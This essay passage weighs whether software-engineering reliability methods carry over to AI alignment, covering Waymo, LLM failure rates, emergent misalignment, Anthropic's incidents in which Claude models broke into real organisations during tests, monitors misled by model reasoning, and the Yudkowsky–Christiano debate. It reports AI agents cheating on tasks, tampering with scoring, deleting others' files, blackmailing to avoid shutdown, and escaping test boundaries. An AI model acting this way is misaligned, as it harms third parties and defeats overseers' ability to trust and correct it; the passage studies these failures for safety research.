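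Waymo learned its crash rate, and many of its cars' faults, by driving among the public, first in a few places and then in more. It did not know the rate before it carried passengers. School-bus cameras, bystanders' videos and the company's own monitoring revealed problems. Eight weeks after the first known school-bus failure, engineers fixed the cause they had found, and California removed the cars from its freeways within a week of the November incidents. Even after the Cruise accident, which was a disaster for the woman involved, people could take all of Cruise's other cars off the road.

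Luck and timing also mattered. All the affected Waymos had the school-bus fault by late September, but they met buses one at a time, on different streets, and the early cases hurt nobody, so engineers could study them before a worse one occurred. If a shared fault had made every car fail at once, there would have been no early cases to learn from.

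## Whether defects can be counted in large language models

To calculate a program's defect density, engineers need a unit of size, a specification to check the program against, and a way to locate each fault. They also expect to be able to fix a fault without changing everything else. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding agents, meet these conditions poorly. Their failure rates are easier to measure, because a tester can count failures without looking inside the system.

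### Size and specification

The obvious unit of size for a model is the parameter, one of the numbers that training adjusts. If each parameter counts as a line of code, a model with a trillion parameters would contain 2.4 million defects at the Shuttle's rate of 0.0024 per thousand lines, and between 1 billion and 25 billion at McConnell's range of rates for ordinary software.

These figures mean nothing, because a parameter is not right or wrong by itself. If a programmer changes a 3 to a 4 in the pump program, the pump stops at a different level. But a developer can round every parameter in a language model to save memory, and most answers stay about the same. A model also has the same number of parameters before training, when it produces gibberish, as after.

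Developers do write specifications of a kind, including OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Both are in ordinary language and leave a lot to judgement, so two careful readers can disagree about whether an answer complies. They would agree far more often about a narrow rule, such as never giving instructions for making a particular poison. But even that rule is much less exact than the numerical properties that researchers proved about small collision-avoidance networks.

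A written specification can also help shape the model. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents that discussed their Model Spec, then gave them the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which Model Spec the documents had discussed, so the alignment training examples alone do not determine how a model will behave.

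This is useful for developers, but it makes the specification a less independent check. A model trained on a mistaken passage may learn the mistake, whereas libcrux's programmers did not copy the wrong constant from its specification.

### Looking for the fault

A reviewer can point to the line in the pump program that divides by zero. The nearest equivalent in a language model would be a small group of units, or neurons, that produce a bad behaviour. Many researchers have doubted that people could interpret individual neurons, because some seemed to respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

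In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that people can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. Almost no neurons in the last layer of one early image network were easy to interpret, but at least 99% were after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data. Cammarata calls the general claim a working hypothesis.

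Understanding the parts of a large language model may not reveal its defects. Every neuron could have a sensible function, and the model could still misbehave when an unusual request activates neurons in a new combination.

In a September 2026 assessment of security incidents involving its models, Anthropic examined what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that it should stop. Its researchers had the models, copies saved during training, and the training records, but they found no single cause. Measurements of the models' internal activity gave only weak evidence about whether their written reasoning matched that activity.

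They did find a likely contributor in the training process. Some training exercises give a model an impossible task and reward it only for accepting failure. Anthropic had trained one version of Claude Mythos 5 with a few such exercises and another without them. It released the second because employees found it more usable and tests showed only a small difference in safety. In a later experiment, a version trained on a wider set of alignment exercises averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

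Anthropic now considers the omission a mistake. The Shuttle group also asked what in its process had let each error through, but it could identify the faulty line of code too.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers usually repair a model's behaviour by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen examples. The effects can spread well beyond the subject of those examples.

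In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering requests for code with insecure code, without mentioning the flaws. They then asked the model a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. It gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, saying, for example, that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers to these questions.

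When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a class on security, the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared, so the content of the code alone did not explain it. One explanation is that the original examples taught the model to act like an assistant with bad intentions, and the revised ones did not.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage from fine-tuning on a narrow task is broad but affects some questions much more than others. They could partly predict which questions would be most affected from the model's internal activity on those questions before fine-tuning. They also tried different training schedules to teach the narrow task with less damage elsewhere, but found no good alternative.

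Anthropic saw a similar effect after training a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in exercises that rewarded cheating. In a simplified simulation of a cyberattack that OpenAI's models had carried out in July 2026, this version attacked an unrelated company in 38% of runs. None of the eight ordinary Claude models tested did so.

Repairs to ordinary software can also cause trouble elsewhere, as the corrected library function did on the Shuttle mission STS-49. However, the Shuttle's engineers could list every place that used the function, and they traced the failure to one of them. Nobody can make such a list for a language model's parameters, because answers on unrelated subjects depend on many of the same parameters.

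### Repairs that generalised well

Broad effects help if the training teaches something good. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem Anthropic found a year earlier. In fictional dilemmas, models from several companies sometimes did things such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

The researchers trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour fell to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas, although the training put a person, rather than an AI, in the difficult position. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. The researchers might have thought this last repair had worked if they had looked only at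 the test.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), describes how AI agents proposed and tested training methods to repair ten failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger, while largely preserving the models' general abilities. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced human researchers. All ten failures already had public tests, so the agents could tell whether a repair was working.

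Lindsey (December 2026), who works at Anthropic, was less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

These findings are compatible. The insecure code affected far more than the researchers had trained for, the ethical advice spread in a useful way, and some of the character training did not spread far enough. Developers cannot yet reliably predict which of these will happen, so after each fine-tuning they have to test the whole model again to see whether the repair was local. The developers of the collision-avoidance networks would likewise have to repeat every proof after retraining a network.

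### Cheating rates by model

Defect density is therefore not a useful measure for language models, but failure rate is. In some ways, language models are easier to test than aircraft. Testers can run thousands of identical copies at once. After a failure, they can restart a copy from just before the mistake and see how often it happens again.

In early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published such rates in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

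| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating | Equivalent per million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | 8,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% | 11,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | 41,000 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% | 80,000 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% | 186,000 |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% | 509,000 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% | 628,000 |

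The worst model cheated nearly 80 times as often as the best, so developers can evidently do a lot to reduce this kind of failure. But even the best model, Astra, had a very high failure rate by the standards of critical software, about 80 times the one failure in 10,000 demands in the British nuclear guidelines.

Each percentage is an average over 25 scenarios, so the rate on a particular task may be different. A model that cheated in 20% of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would also score 0.8%, but a customer who used it only for that kind of task would see it cheat 20% of the time.

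To show with 95% confidence that a model cheats in fewer than one run in a million, a developer would need about 3 million runs without any cheating, by the rule of three. If each run lasts ten minutes, one copy would need 57 years, but a thousand copies could finish in three weeks. That much testing is expensive but possible, unlike the 340,000 years needed for aviation's target.

The calculation assumes that testers notice every failure. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to look for cheating in records of agents' work, and warns that its rates are lower bounds because the detector may miss cases. NIST, the American standards agency, similarly describes its counts as what its tool detected, not as a model's true behaviour. If a detector catches only 60% of cheating, the calculation requires 5 million runs instead of 3 million, but testers can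 make this correction only if they know how much the detector misses.

The result also applies to only one version of the model. Gray Swan lists three Google models dated between 10 and 18 November 2026, so a newer model could easily come out before a three-week test finished.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

A failure rate of one in a million may not be low enough, because people send language models billions of requests a day, and each billion would produce a thousand failures. Testers cannot try billions of requests before every release, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate rare failures from smaller samples.

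Unlike ordinary programs, a language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Testers can therefore calculate how likely a particular harmful answer is, even if the model never gives it during the test.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, calculate this probability for each request in a sample, then look at the most dangerous requests. They assume that the highest probability grows with the size of the sample, and that its logarithm shrinks towards zero by the same proportion each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

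Suppose the worst of 100 requests produces a harmful answer with probability e⁻⁸, and the worst of 1,000 does so with probability e⁻⁴. The exponent halved when the number of requests grew tenfold, so the forecast is that it will halve again with each further tenfold increase.

| Number of requests | Highest probability of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | e⁻⁸, or 0.03% | Measured |
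| 1,000 | e⁻⁴, or 1.8% | Measured |
| 10,000 | e⁻², or 14% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | e⁻¹, or 37% | Forecast |

In this invented example, a tester who sampled one answer to each of 1,000 requests might well see nothing wrong. Even so, according to the forecast, a set of 100,000 requests would probably include at least one that produces a harmful answer more than a third of the times it is sent. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten most dangerous requests in the sample.

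The method was tested on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 requests were used to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all tests of this kind, the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they make a model look safer than it is.

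The researchers also forecast how often different instructions would lead a model to choose actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. These forecasts were fairly accurate too, but the tests used multiple-choice questions, and a model may act differently when doing a real task.

Jones and colleagues also found that the total risk could be high even when no single request was especially dangerous. Many small probabilities added up, as they did for the rare faults in Adams's IBM data.

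A factor of ten is impressive for an event too rare to observe, but the forecast depends on the pattern continuing. Jones and colleagues checked this only up to samples a thousand times larger than the original. Some behaviours may not follow any pattern. In another of Betley and colleagues' experiments, a fine-tuned model misbehaved broadly only when the request contained a particular trigger. A sample without the trigger would probably not reveal the problem.

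*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, by Wu and Hilton (2024), tackles a narrower problem with small models. The task is to estimate how often a model's top choice for the next word will be one particular, very unlikely word, given prompts of a known kind. Wu and Hilton compared two approaches:

- Importance sampling searches for prompts that produce the rare word, then corrects for how seldom such prompts would come up by chance.
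- Activation extrapolation fits a curve to numbers inside the model and uses it to estimate how often they would reach the level that produces the word.

For two of the models, the importance sampling methods reduced the average error score by 49% to 66% compared with always giving the same estimate. The better extrapolation method reduced it by 28% to 41%.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports problems with both approaches. For the rarest words, the search often finds no prompt that works, so the estimate is zero. Extrapolation tends to overestimate, because a few numbers inside language models take extreme values more often than the fitted curves predict. The paper proposes breaking a rare event into a series of more common steps. If each of nine successive steps has a one in ten chance of being reached from the one before, the event has a one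 in a billion chance, and testers can measure each step with a modest number of samples.

None of this work yet covers an agent that spends hours on a task, where a failure may depend on a long series of actions. Jones and colleagues also assumed that requests after deployment would resemble those in the test. They noted that this might be false, mainly because attackers adapt to the model and users find new uses for it.

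### Why a measured rate may not hold in use

Some users deliberately search for requests that make a model fail. In Gray Swan's public competition in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, trying to get past their safeguards, and 2.8% of the attempts worked. Only 26% of the participants ever succeeded, although they sent more than 1,200 messages each on average. If every message had had the same 2.8% chance, nearly everyone who sent that many would have succeeded at least once. Some participants probably gave up early, but the gap also suggests that success depended on skill or on which model a person attacked. A skilled attacker may therefore make a model fail far more often than the average rate implies.

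Rates also depend on what other AI agents are doing. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated when alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents also copied cheats labelled as rejected.

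In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A tester who measured agents one at a time would have missed most of this. The rule of three assumes that one failure does not make another more likely, and these agents violated that assumption.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. The usual worry is that it will behave better, which would make the measured failure rate too low. Anthropic's assessment also describes some models that treated harmful actions as acceptable because they had concluded that nothing around them was real. When that conclusion is correct, the test may exaggerate how much harm the model would do in real use, but a model that mistakes real use for a test can cause actual harm by the same reasoning.

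### Tests that reached real systems

The incidents behind the assessment happened during cybersecurity tests in which Claude models had to find a piece of secret information by breaking into a practice computer. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error left the internet connected. An outside company had built the tests. In four incidents, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems.

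Anthropic first reported three of the incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), where it treated them mainly as operational failures. The models had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, and Anthropic took this as a sign that they had been misled. By September it had concluded that the models had also ignored or misread strong evidence that the systems were real.

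Claude Mythos 5 kept stating that it was in a simulation. When researchers replayed parts of the incident and gave it clearer evidence that the situation was real, it usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An unreleased research model realised that its target was real and stopped, but it stopped only about 5% of the time when researchers replayed that moment.

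Like Ariane 5 and the Patriot, the tests had left their operating envelope. The assumption that there was no internet access was written in the models' instructions, but it was false. A check at the start of each run could have revealed this, and stopping the test would have been a safe response. Anthropic has since added monitors that halt a run when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet. It believes none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly isolated.

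The incidents also show that an overall failure rate can reveal little about how a model behaves under particular conditions. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found nothing else as serious as these four incidents, which involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million. But few of those records probably combined an open connection with an impossible task and mixed signs of whether the surroundings were real. When Anthropic recreated such conditions in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%.

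Those percentages come from tests in which an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so they are not failure rates for ordinary use. Nobody knows how often similar conditions arise in practice. The newer models also took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

One of Anthropic's monitors, a language model, would probably have missed the most serious incident. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could also read the model's written reasoning, and about half when researchers removed that reasoning. The reasoning had led the monitor to treat the surroundings as simulated. The signallers' screen on the Cambrian line was a poor check for a similar reason.

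Anthropic's tests before release had not shown that its models would behave this badly. The tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was real. Anthropic has now added such exercises but expects its tests still have other gaps.

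## What the software record implies for getting alignment right the first time

Anthropic could investigate its models' break-ins and improve its tests because the damage was limited and people were still in control. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a serious alignment failure in a much more capable system would leave nobody able to do the same.

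### The argument from a single attempt

Combined with the software record, their view leads to a pessimistic argument with four premises:

1. Some alignment failures cannot be corrected afterwards.
2. Developers therefore need very high reliability the first time they use a system capable of such a failure.
3. Engineers have reached very high reliability only with systems that were small, precisely specified and slow to change.
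4. Advanced AI is none of these.

If all four are true, the first attempt will probably fail, unless AI developers have some route to reliability that software engineers lacked.

The argument does not show that alignment is impossible. Yudkowsky has written that with unlimited retries, people would work out within a hundred years which ideas succeed. He expects failure because he thinks they will not get those retries.

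Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book relies on vague theoretical arguments, parables and analogies instead of evidence. Comparing AI with flight software is also an analogy, but parts of the argument can be checked against the software's track record.

### What developers can learn beforehand

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022) agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but argues that they can learn from experiments and failures before then. Researchers can already produce alignment failures in small models and study them. He thinks the lack of a second chance is a much bigger problem for institutions than for science. Companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it before it is too late.

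The Space Shuttle supports his distinction. Its first flight carried a crew, so the software had to work the first time. It did, after thousands of corrections, although four potentially fatal faults remained and did no harm only by luck. Rehearsals are most useful when they include the conditions of the real event. The first Ariane 5 also had years of preparation, but nobody had tested its guidance units on the new trajectory.

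For AI, the hardest condition to rehearse is a real opportunity to take control. Developers can safely train and test a model only while it is too weak to do irreparable damage, but they need it to keep behaving well once it is strong enough to do such damage. Yudkowsky argues that some problems will first appear at that point, such as the possibility that a model behaves well in order to deceive its developers. If this problem appears about as early as the average one, he reasons, then roughly half of all alignment problems will appear after it, when good behaviour is no longer reliable evidence of alignment.

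Christiano replies that researchers can study this kind of deception in advance. He thinks the later problems it hides add little to the overall risk, because failing to solve deception would already be a disaster, and solving it would let researchers see and work on them.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about how large the final step in AI ability will be. Christiano expects developers to keep training models as their abilities gradually increase, so alignment never has to carry over from a weak system to a vastly stronger one. He also expects AI to speed up alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. A comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* raises the possibility that progress could be gradual and predictable until AI systems can do research by themselves, and then jump far beyond human ability unless someone stops it.

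Slow adoption might also give people time to learn. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical areas. This would help if the danger came from hospitals or power stations using AI too early, but less if it came from an AI developer using a new model for its own research, which the developer can do before any customer has access.

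Anthropic's security incidents give each side some support. The models failed in serious ways while people could still correct them, as Christiano would expect. But the company's earlier tests had not predicted the behaviour, and its researchers could not find a single cause even afterwards.

### Three possible targets

"Very high reliability" could mean that a system has no faults, that it rarely does harm, or that it never does irreparable harm. The software record is encouraging for some of these targets and discouraging for others.

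| Target | Closest evidence from software | Difficulty for advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| No faults at all | seL4's verified code and the code generated for Line 14 have no known faults | Nobody can list a language model's faults or state precisely what would count as one |
| A low rate of harmful acts | Airliners and Waymo's cars | Measured rates may not hold in new conditions or against attackers |
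| No irrecoverable failure | Trains that stop, and a helicopter that kept flying safely while attackers controlled part of its software | People must notice the failure and still be able to stop the system |

The premise that engineers have succeeded only with small, specified, stable systems is roughly true of the first target but less true of the second. Waymo's service relies on large learned components and changes often, yet it has a much lower rate of serious crashes than human drivers. A large system can meet the third target without being reliable as a whole, if a small part of it can contain the damage.

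Pessimists about AI alignment would accept a system with faults. Yudkowsky has written that he would accept a powerful AI that carried out some crucial task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks developers are not on course to meet even this standard, which is far below aviation's, so showing that perfection is unnecessary does not answer him.

A low rate of harmful acts may not prevent an irrecoverable failure. Suppose AI systems perform a billion tasks a day and do something harmful in one task in a million. They will commit about 3.65 million harmful acts in ten years. To keep the total chance of an irrecoverable one at 1%, the chance for each harmful act must average no more than one in 365 million. An agent that trains its own successor might cause irrecoverable harm, while a chatbot that insults a customer would not. Limiting what AI systems control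 could therefore reduce the danger more than halving the rate of harmful acts would.

That calculation treats each act as a separate accident, but all copies of a model have the same weights. If one copy would seize control given a good opportunity, the others probably would too. The danger is then better described in the way Rushby described the risk from flight software, as a product of two probabilities:

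P(irrecoverable failure) = P(model would do it) × P(it gets the chance and succeeds, if it would).

Alignment training is meant to make a model less likely to attempt harm when it appears to have a real chance of success. Monitoring, isolation and limits on the model's authority make such an attempt less likely to succeed. Three million harmless test runs would support a claim about how often the model misbehaves in ordinary work. But if none of those runs appeared to offer a real chance of success, they would provide little evidence about what the model would do when it had one.

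### Whether trained networks are like insecure software

The pessimists' main reason for expecting failure comes from computer security. In MIRI's fictional dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a security expert imagines a program that accepts one kilobyte of input and misbehaves on 10¹⁰⁰ of the about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. A random input therefore has about a one in 10²³⁰⁰ chance of causing trouble. A tester trying a billion random inputs a second would never find a bad one, but an attacker who understands the program might find one in an afternoon.

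The expert explains that the important factor is the search, whether or not an enemy is conducting it. A powerful AI pursuing its goal would also search through unusual possibilities, including some its designers had not imagined. A failure rate measured on ordinary inputs would then be a poor guide, because the search would tend to reach cases that almost never arise in ordinary use.

The dialogue recommends designs that depend on fewer assumptions. A programmer protecting a file of passwords might encrypt it and hide the key elsewhere on the disk. But a single flaw that lets an attacker read the whole disk defeats both measures, much as difficult inputs defeated several of Knight and Leveson's separately written programs. A better design stores only a scrambled version of each password, which the computer can use to check a login but cannot turn back into the password. Security then depends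 less on keeping the file secret.

For AI, the dialogue suggests that a system should pause when its abilities improve by more than a set amount, and should use new methods only after a person approves them. People then need neither to guess how fast it might improve nor to react in time to stop it. Railway signalling already works this way, since a train needs permission to move and stops without it.

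In the sequel, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), the expert advises a company that plans to add security to its trading drones after building a prototype. She warns that robustness cannot be added at the end. She estimates that a novel secure system takes at least 50% longer to build than an insecure one, or two years longer, whichever is less, and calls this a very optimistic lower bound.

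She also doubts that a little extra care would help. If the odds against success are a million to one, improving them fivefold raises the chance from 0.0001% to 0.0005%. The same improvement raises a 15% chance to about 47%. The odds are invented for a badly run company, so they are not an estimate for AI. But they show why pessimists can see almost no benefit in modest safety improvements that optimists value highly.

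The software record supports the expert's view about cost. Including its proof and the necessary tools, seL4 took nearly six times as much work as ordinary engineering would have. The record gives less support to her view about adding robustness later. The Shuttle team found and removed the software's last five known life-threatening faults after it had been flying for years. They could do this because the fleet was on the ground and they could take their time.

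#### The case that networks are easier to correct

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argued in a 2023 essay, *AI is easy to control*, that the risk of human extinction from AI is only about 1%. Their main arguments, quoted in Byrnes (2023), *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, are that most children grow into reasonably decent adults even though parents and teachers can influence their brains only from outside, and that AI developers have more control because they can inspect and change every number in a network, reset a model's memory, and repeat an experiment as often as they like.

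Pope and Belrose also think training would tend to remove a secret plan to harm people, because the parts of the network devoted to the plan would be more useful for the training task, and training should gradually repurpose them.

Networks are also less brittle than code in some ways. Swapping two neighbouring layers of a language model often does little harm, whereas swapping two steps of an encryption program usually ruins it. Also, nobody is searching for weaknesses while a model learns its values. A security measure that blocks 99% of attacks may soon block almost none because attackers adapt, but relying on a training method that produces good values 99% of the time does not make it less reliable. Users attack models after release, but that is a separate problem from a model having harmful goals.

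A model with roughly the right values might help to correct its own errors. Extreme pain or exhaustion could make almost anyone act badly, but decent people try to avoid such situations. A model that cared about its developers' intentions could likewise report its mistakes and ask for help in unfamiliar conditions. Flight software has no comparable tendency. This is the best reason to think that alignment might tolerate small errors that high-assurance software cannot.

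#### The pessimists' answers

In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, Soares replies that having a network's weights is very different from understanding what they do. He finds hope in access to the weights, but the slow pace of interpretability research gives him reason to doubt that understanding will arrive in time.

Byrnes accepts that much of the optimistic case would be plausible if future AI were trained like today's language models, but he expects a system that keeps learning as it works. Its weights would change after every experiment, so the experiment's results might no longer apply. Software engineers have the same problem when a program changes after testing, but this system would change without anyone deciding to release a new version. Byrnes also notes that people can keep a secret desire for years without their brains erasing it, so learning does not always remove hidden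 goals.

He thinks even an easy technical solution might not prevent a disaster, because some people would not use it. Ambition, curiosity or a belief that nothing could go wrong might lead them to deliberately build an AI that ruthlessly pursues some goal.

Another weakness in the hope that a model would help correct itself is that the errors may be in its willingness to accept correction. Yudkowsky argues that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to avoid being shut down, since it cannot achieve the goal afterwards. MIRI tried and failed to define an agent that would let people shut it down but would not try to cause the shutdown itself. Christiano considers this failure weak evidence that the problem is hard, because society has spent so little effort on it. He adds that MIRI would probably fail at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve.

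Experiments on fine-tuning give mixed evidence on whether repairing a neural network is like repairing brittle code. Networks tolerate small random changes to their weights, but narrow training can change their behaviour on unrelated subjects, for better or worse. The comparison therefore overstates the risk of repairs in general, but not the difficulty of predicting what a particular repair will do.

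### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to apply the methods of high-assurance software directly to AI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that an AI system should come with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

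Suppose an AI controls the pump that fills a water tank. The world model might describe how fast the water rises and how inaccurate the sensor can be. The specification might limit the chance of flooding to one in a million per year. The verifier would check a proof that the AI's commands keep the risk within that limit. If the tank has a crack that the world model omits, the cellar floods even though the proof is valid.

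The proposal addresses this by requiring the world model to cover every future effect relevant to safety, and to overestimate the dangers where feasible. For example, the model could include some chance of a crack at any height. The guarantee can be a full proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a limit that improves with more computation. Where people cannot agree on one specification or world model, developers can use several and give each a probability.

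The main objection is that nobody can describe the physical world well enough. A processor is designed and has a detailed manual, yet the usual formal models of processors left out the behaviour that made Meltdown possible. A general-purpose AI would act on people, companies and other computers, which have no such manual. The specification would also have to define harm. Dalrymple and colleagues cite theoretical definitions based on what an action causes, but acknowledge that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalise.

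Even a small chance that the world model is wrong can greatly weaken the guarantee a proof provides. If a proof limits the risk of catastrophe to one in a billion when the model is right, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits an important danger, then the proof only guarantees an overall risk of at most about 1%. Lowering that figure would require better knowledge of the world, because a better proof would reduce only the one-in-a-billion part.

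The objection is weaker for narrow tasks. Engineers can describe the voltages in a power grid or the movements of two aircraft much more completely than they can describe a society. They could also combine a complicated AI controller with a simple monitor and a backup, and prove that the combination stays within limits. Rushby favoured a similar arrangement for aircraft. Such systems would make the world safe only if people used them in place of general-purpose AI.

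#### ARIA's change of plan

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been testing these ideas since 2024 in a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, which David Dalrymple originally led. One aim was to build agreement that powerful AI should act on the world only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's proposed actions against a specification.

ARIA cancelled a project to develop specialised AI for the programme because general models were improving and Dalrymple expected them to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway, as he explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Nora Ammann, who had taken over as director, reported in the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the £18 million set aside for this work went to verification tools instead. She also wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become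 less likely.

The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects that share £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, but the first-round projects will finish as scheduled. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

These projects can produce strong guarantees about software that AI writes or software that confines an AI, but they are less likely to produce one about what a general-purpose AI will do in the world. Containment is still relevant to the third target, since a proved barrier could keep a failure from spreading, as seL4 did on the helicopter. But a barrier cannot stop an AI from giving harmful advice through a channel deliberately left open. A proof also would not have prevented Anthropic's incidents if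 engineers had then connected the barrier to the internet by mistake.

The revised plan also depends partly on alignment. Ammann writes that with a proof checker, people don't have to trust the AI blindly, but that how much it can help still depends on its alignment and reliability. People will have to check the specifications and assumptions with particular care, because the proof checker would not detect errors in them.

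### Safety cases for AI

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can include proofs, but it can also rely on tests, monitoring and limits on how people use the system. This makes it more practical for large AI systems than a complete proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers of sufficiently dangerous systems should have to make such a case, with numbers. They contrast it with red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. If testers find nothing, they may have looked in the wrong place. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its precautions within a day of its release.

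Their simplest example of a quantitative argument is a driverless car that travels a million miles without needing its safety driver. They conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. By the logic of the rule of three, the test supports that claim with only 63% confidence. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on the failure rate is one failure in about 333,000 miles. They add that the argument could no longer hold if other drivers became more aggressive around driverless cars.

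A safety case for an AI agent that writes software might claim that the agent will not cause irrecoverable harm inside one company. The developer could support this claim by showing that the agent lacks the skills to cause such harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would not try. Each of these arguments has a weakness familiar from other systems.

Evidence that an agent lacks a skill applies only to that version with those tools. If engineers give it better tools or train it further, they have to test it again. Evidence that an agent would not use a skill comes largely from its behaviour in tests, and a deceptive agent could behave well only during tests. Dalrymple and colleagues consider this hard to rule out by testing alone.

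Evidence about safeguards can look much stronger than it is. Suppose an agent attempts something dangerous in one run in 10,000, and a monitor misses 1% of attempts. If these failures are independent, a dangerous attempt succeeds about once in a million runs. But the agent's reasoning may also mislead the monitor, as one model's reasoning misled Anthropic's monitor. If the monitor then catches only 1% of attempts, the agent succeeds in nearly one run in 10,000.

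The railway accidents also suggest checking that safety evidence applies to the system in use. The safety case for the Cambrian line relied heavily on a French system with a fault that engineers later corrected there but not in the Welsh version. Ammann raises the same issue for AI-written proofs, which outsiders can rely on only if they can confirm that a proof applies to the system they are assessing. An AI developer that reuses an old safety case for a new model would need to show that the differences between the models do not invalidate it.

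The other check is whether the safety case starts early enough. In Hong Kong, the safety assessor's job covered passenger service but not whether the system was ready for tests with trains, and trains collided during a test. Anthropic's models also broke into real systems during tests. A safety case that covers only public release leaves out training, testing and internal use, where the first attempt with a dangerous system might take place.

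Safety cases are most useful for exposing assumptions that someone can check, but they do not strengthen weak evidence. Requiring a numerical risk estimate may also encourage false precision, as when Shuttle managers put the chance of losing the vehicle at 1 in 100,000.

### How much of the effort goes into assurance

The makers of high-assurance software have spent very different shares of their effort on assurance.

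| Project | Share of effort | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner software, by Hilderman's estimate | 20% to 29% of initial cost | Meeting DO-178C |
| Canarsie line | 51% | Formal requirements |
| Canarsie line | 33% | Guided proof and functional testing |
| AWS authorization engine | About 50% | Specification and testing, not counting proof |
| seL4 | 90% | Specifications, correctness proof and proof tools |

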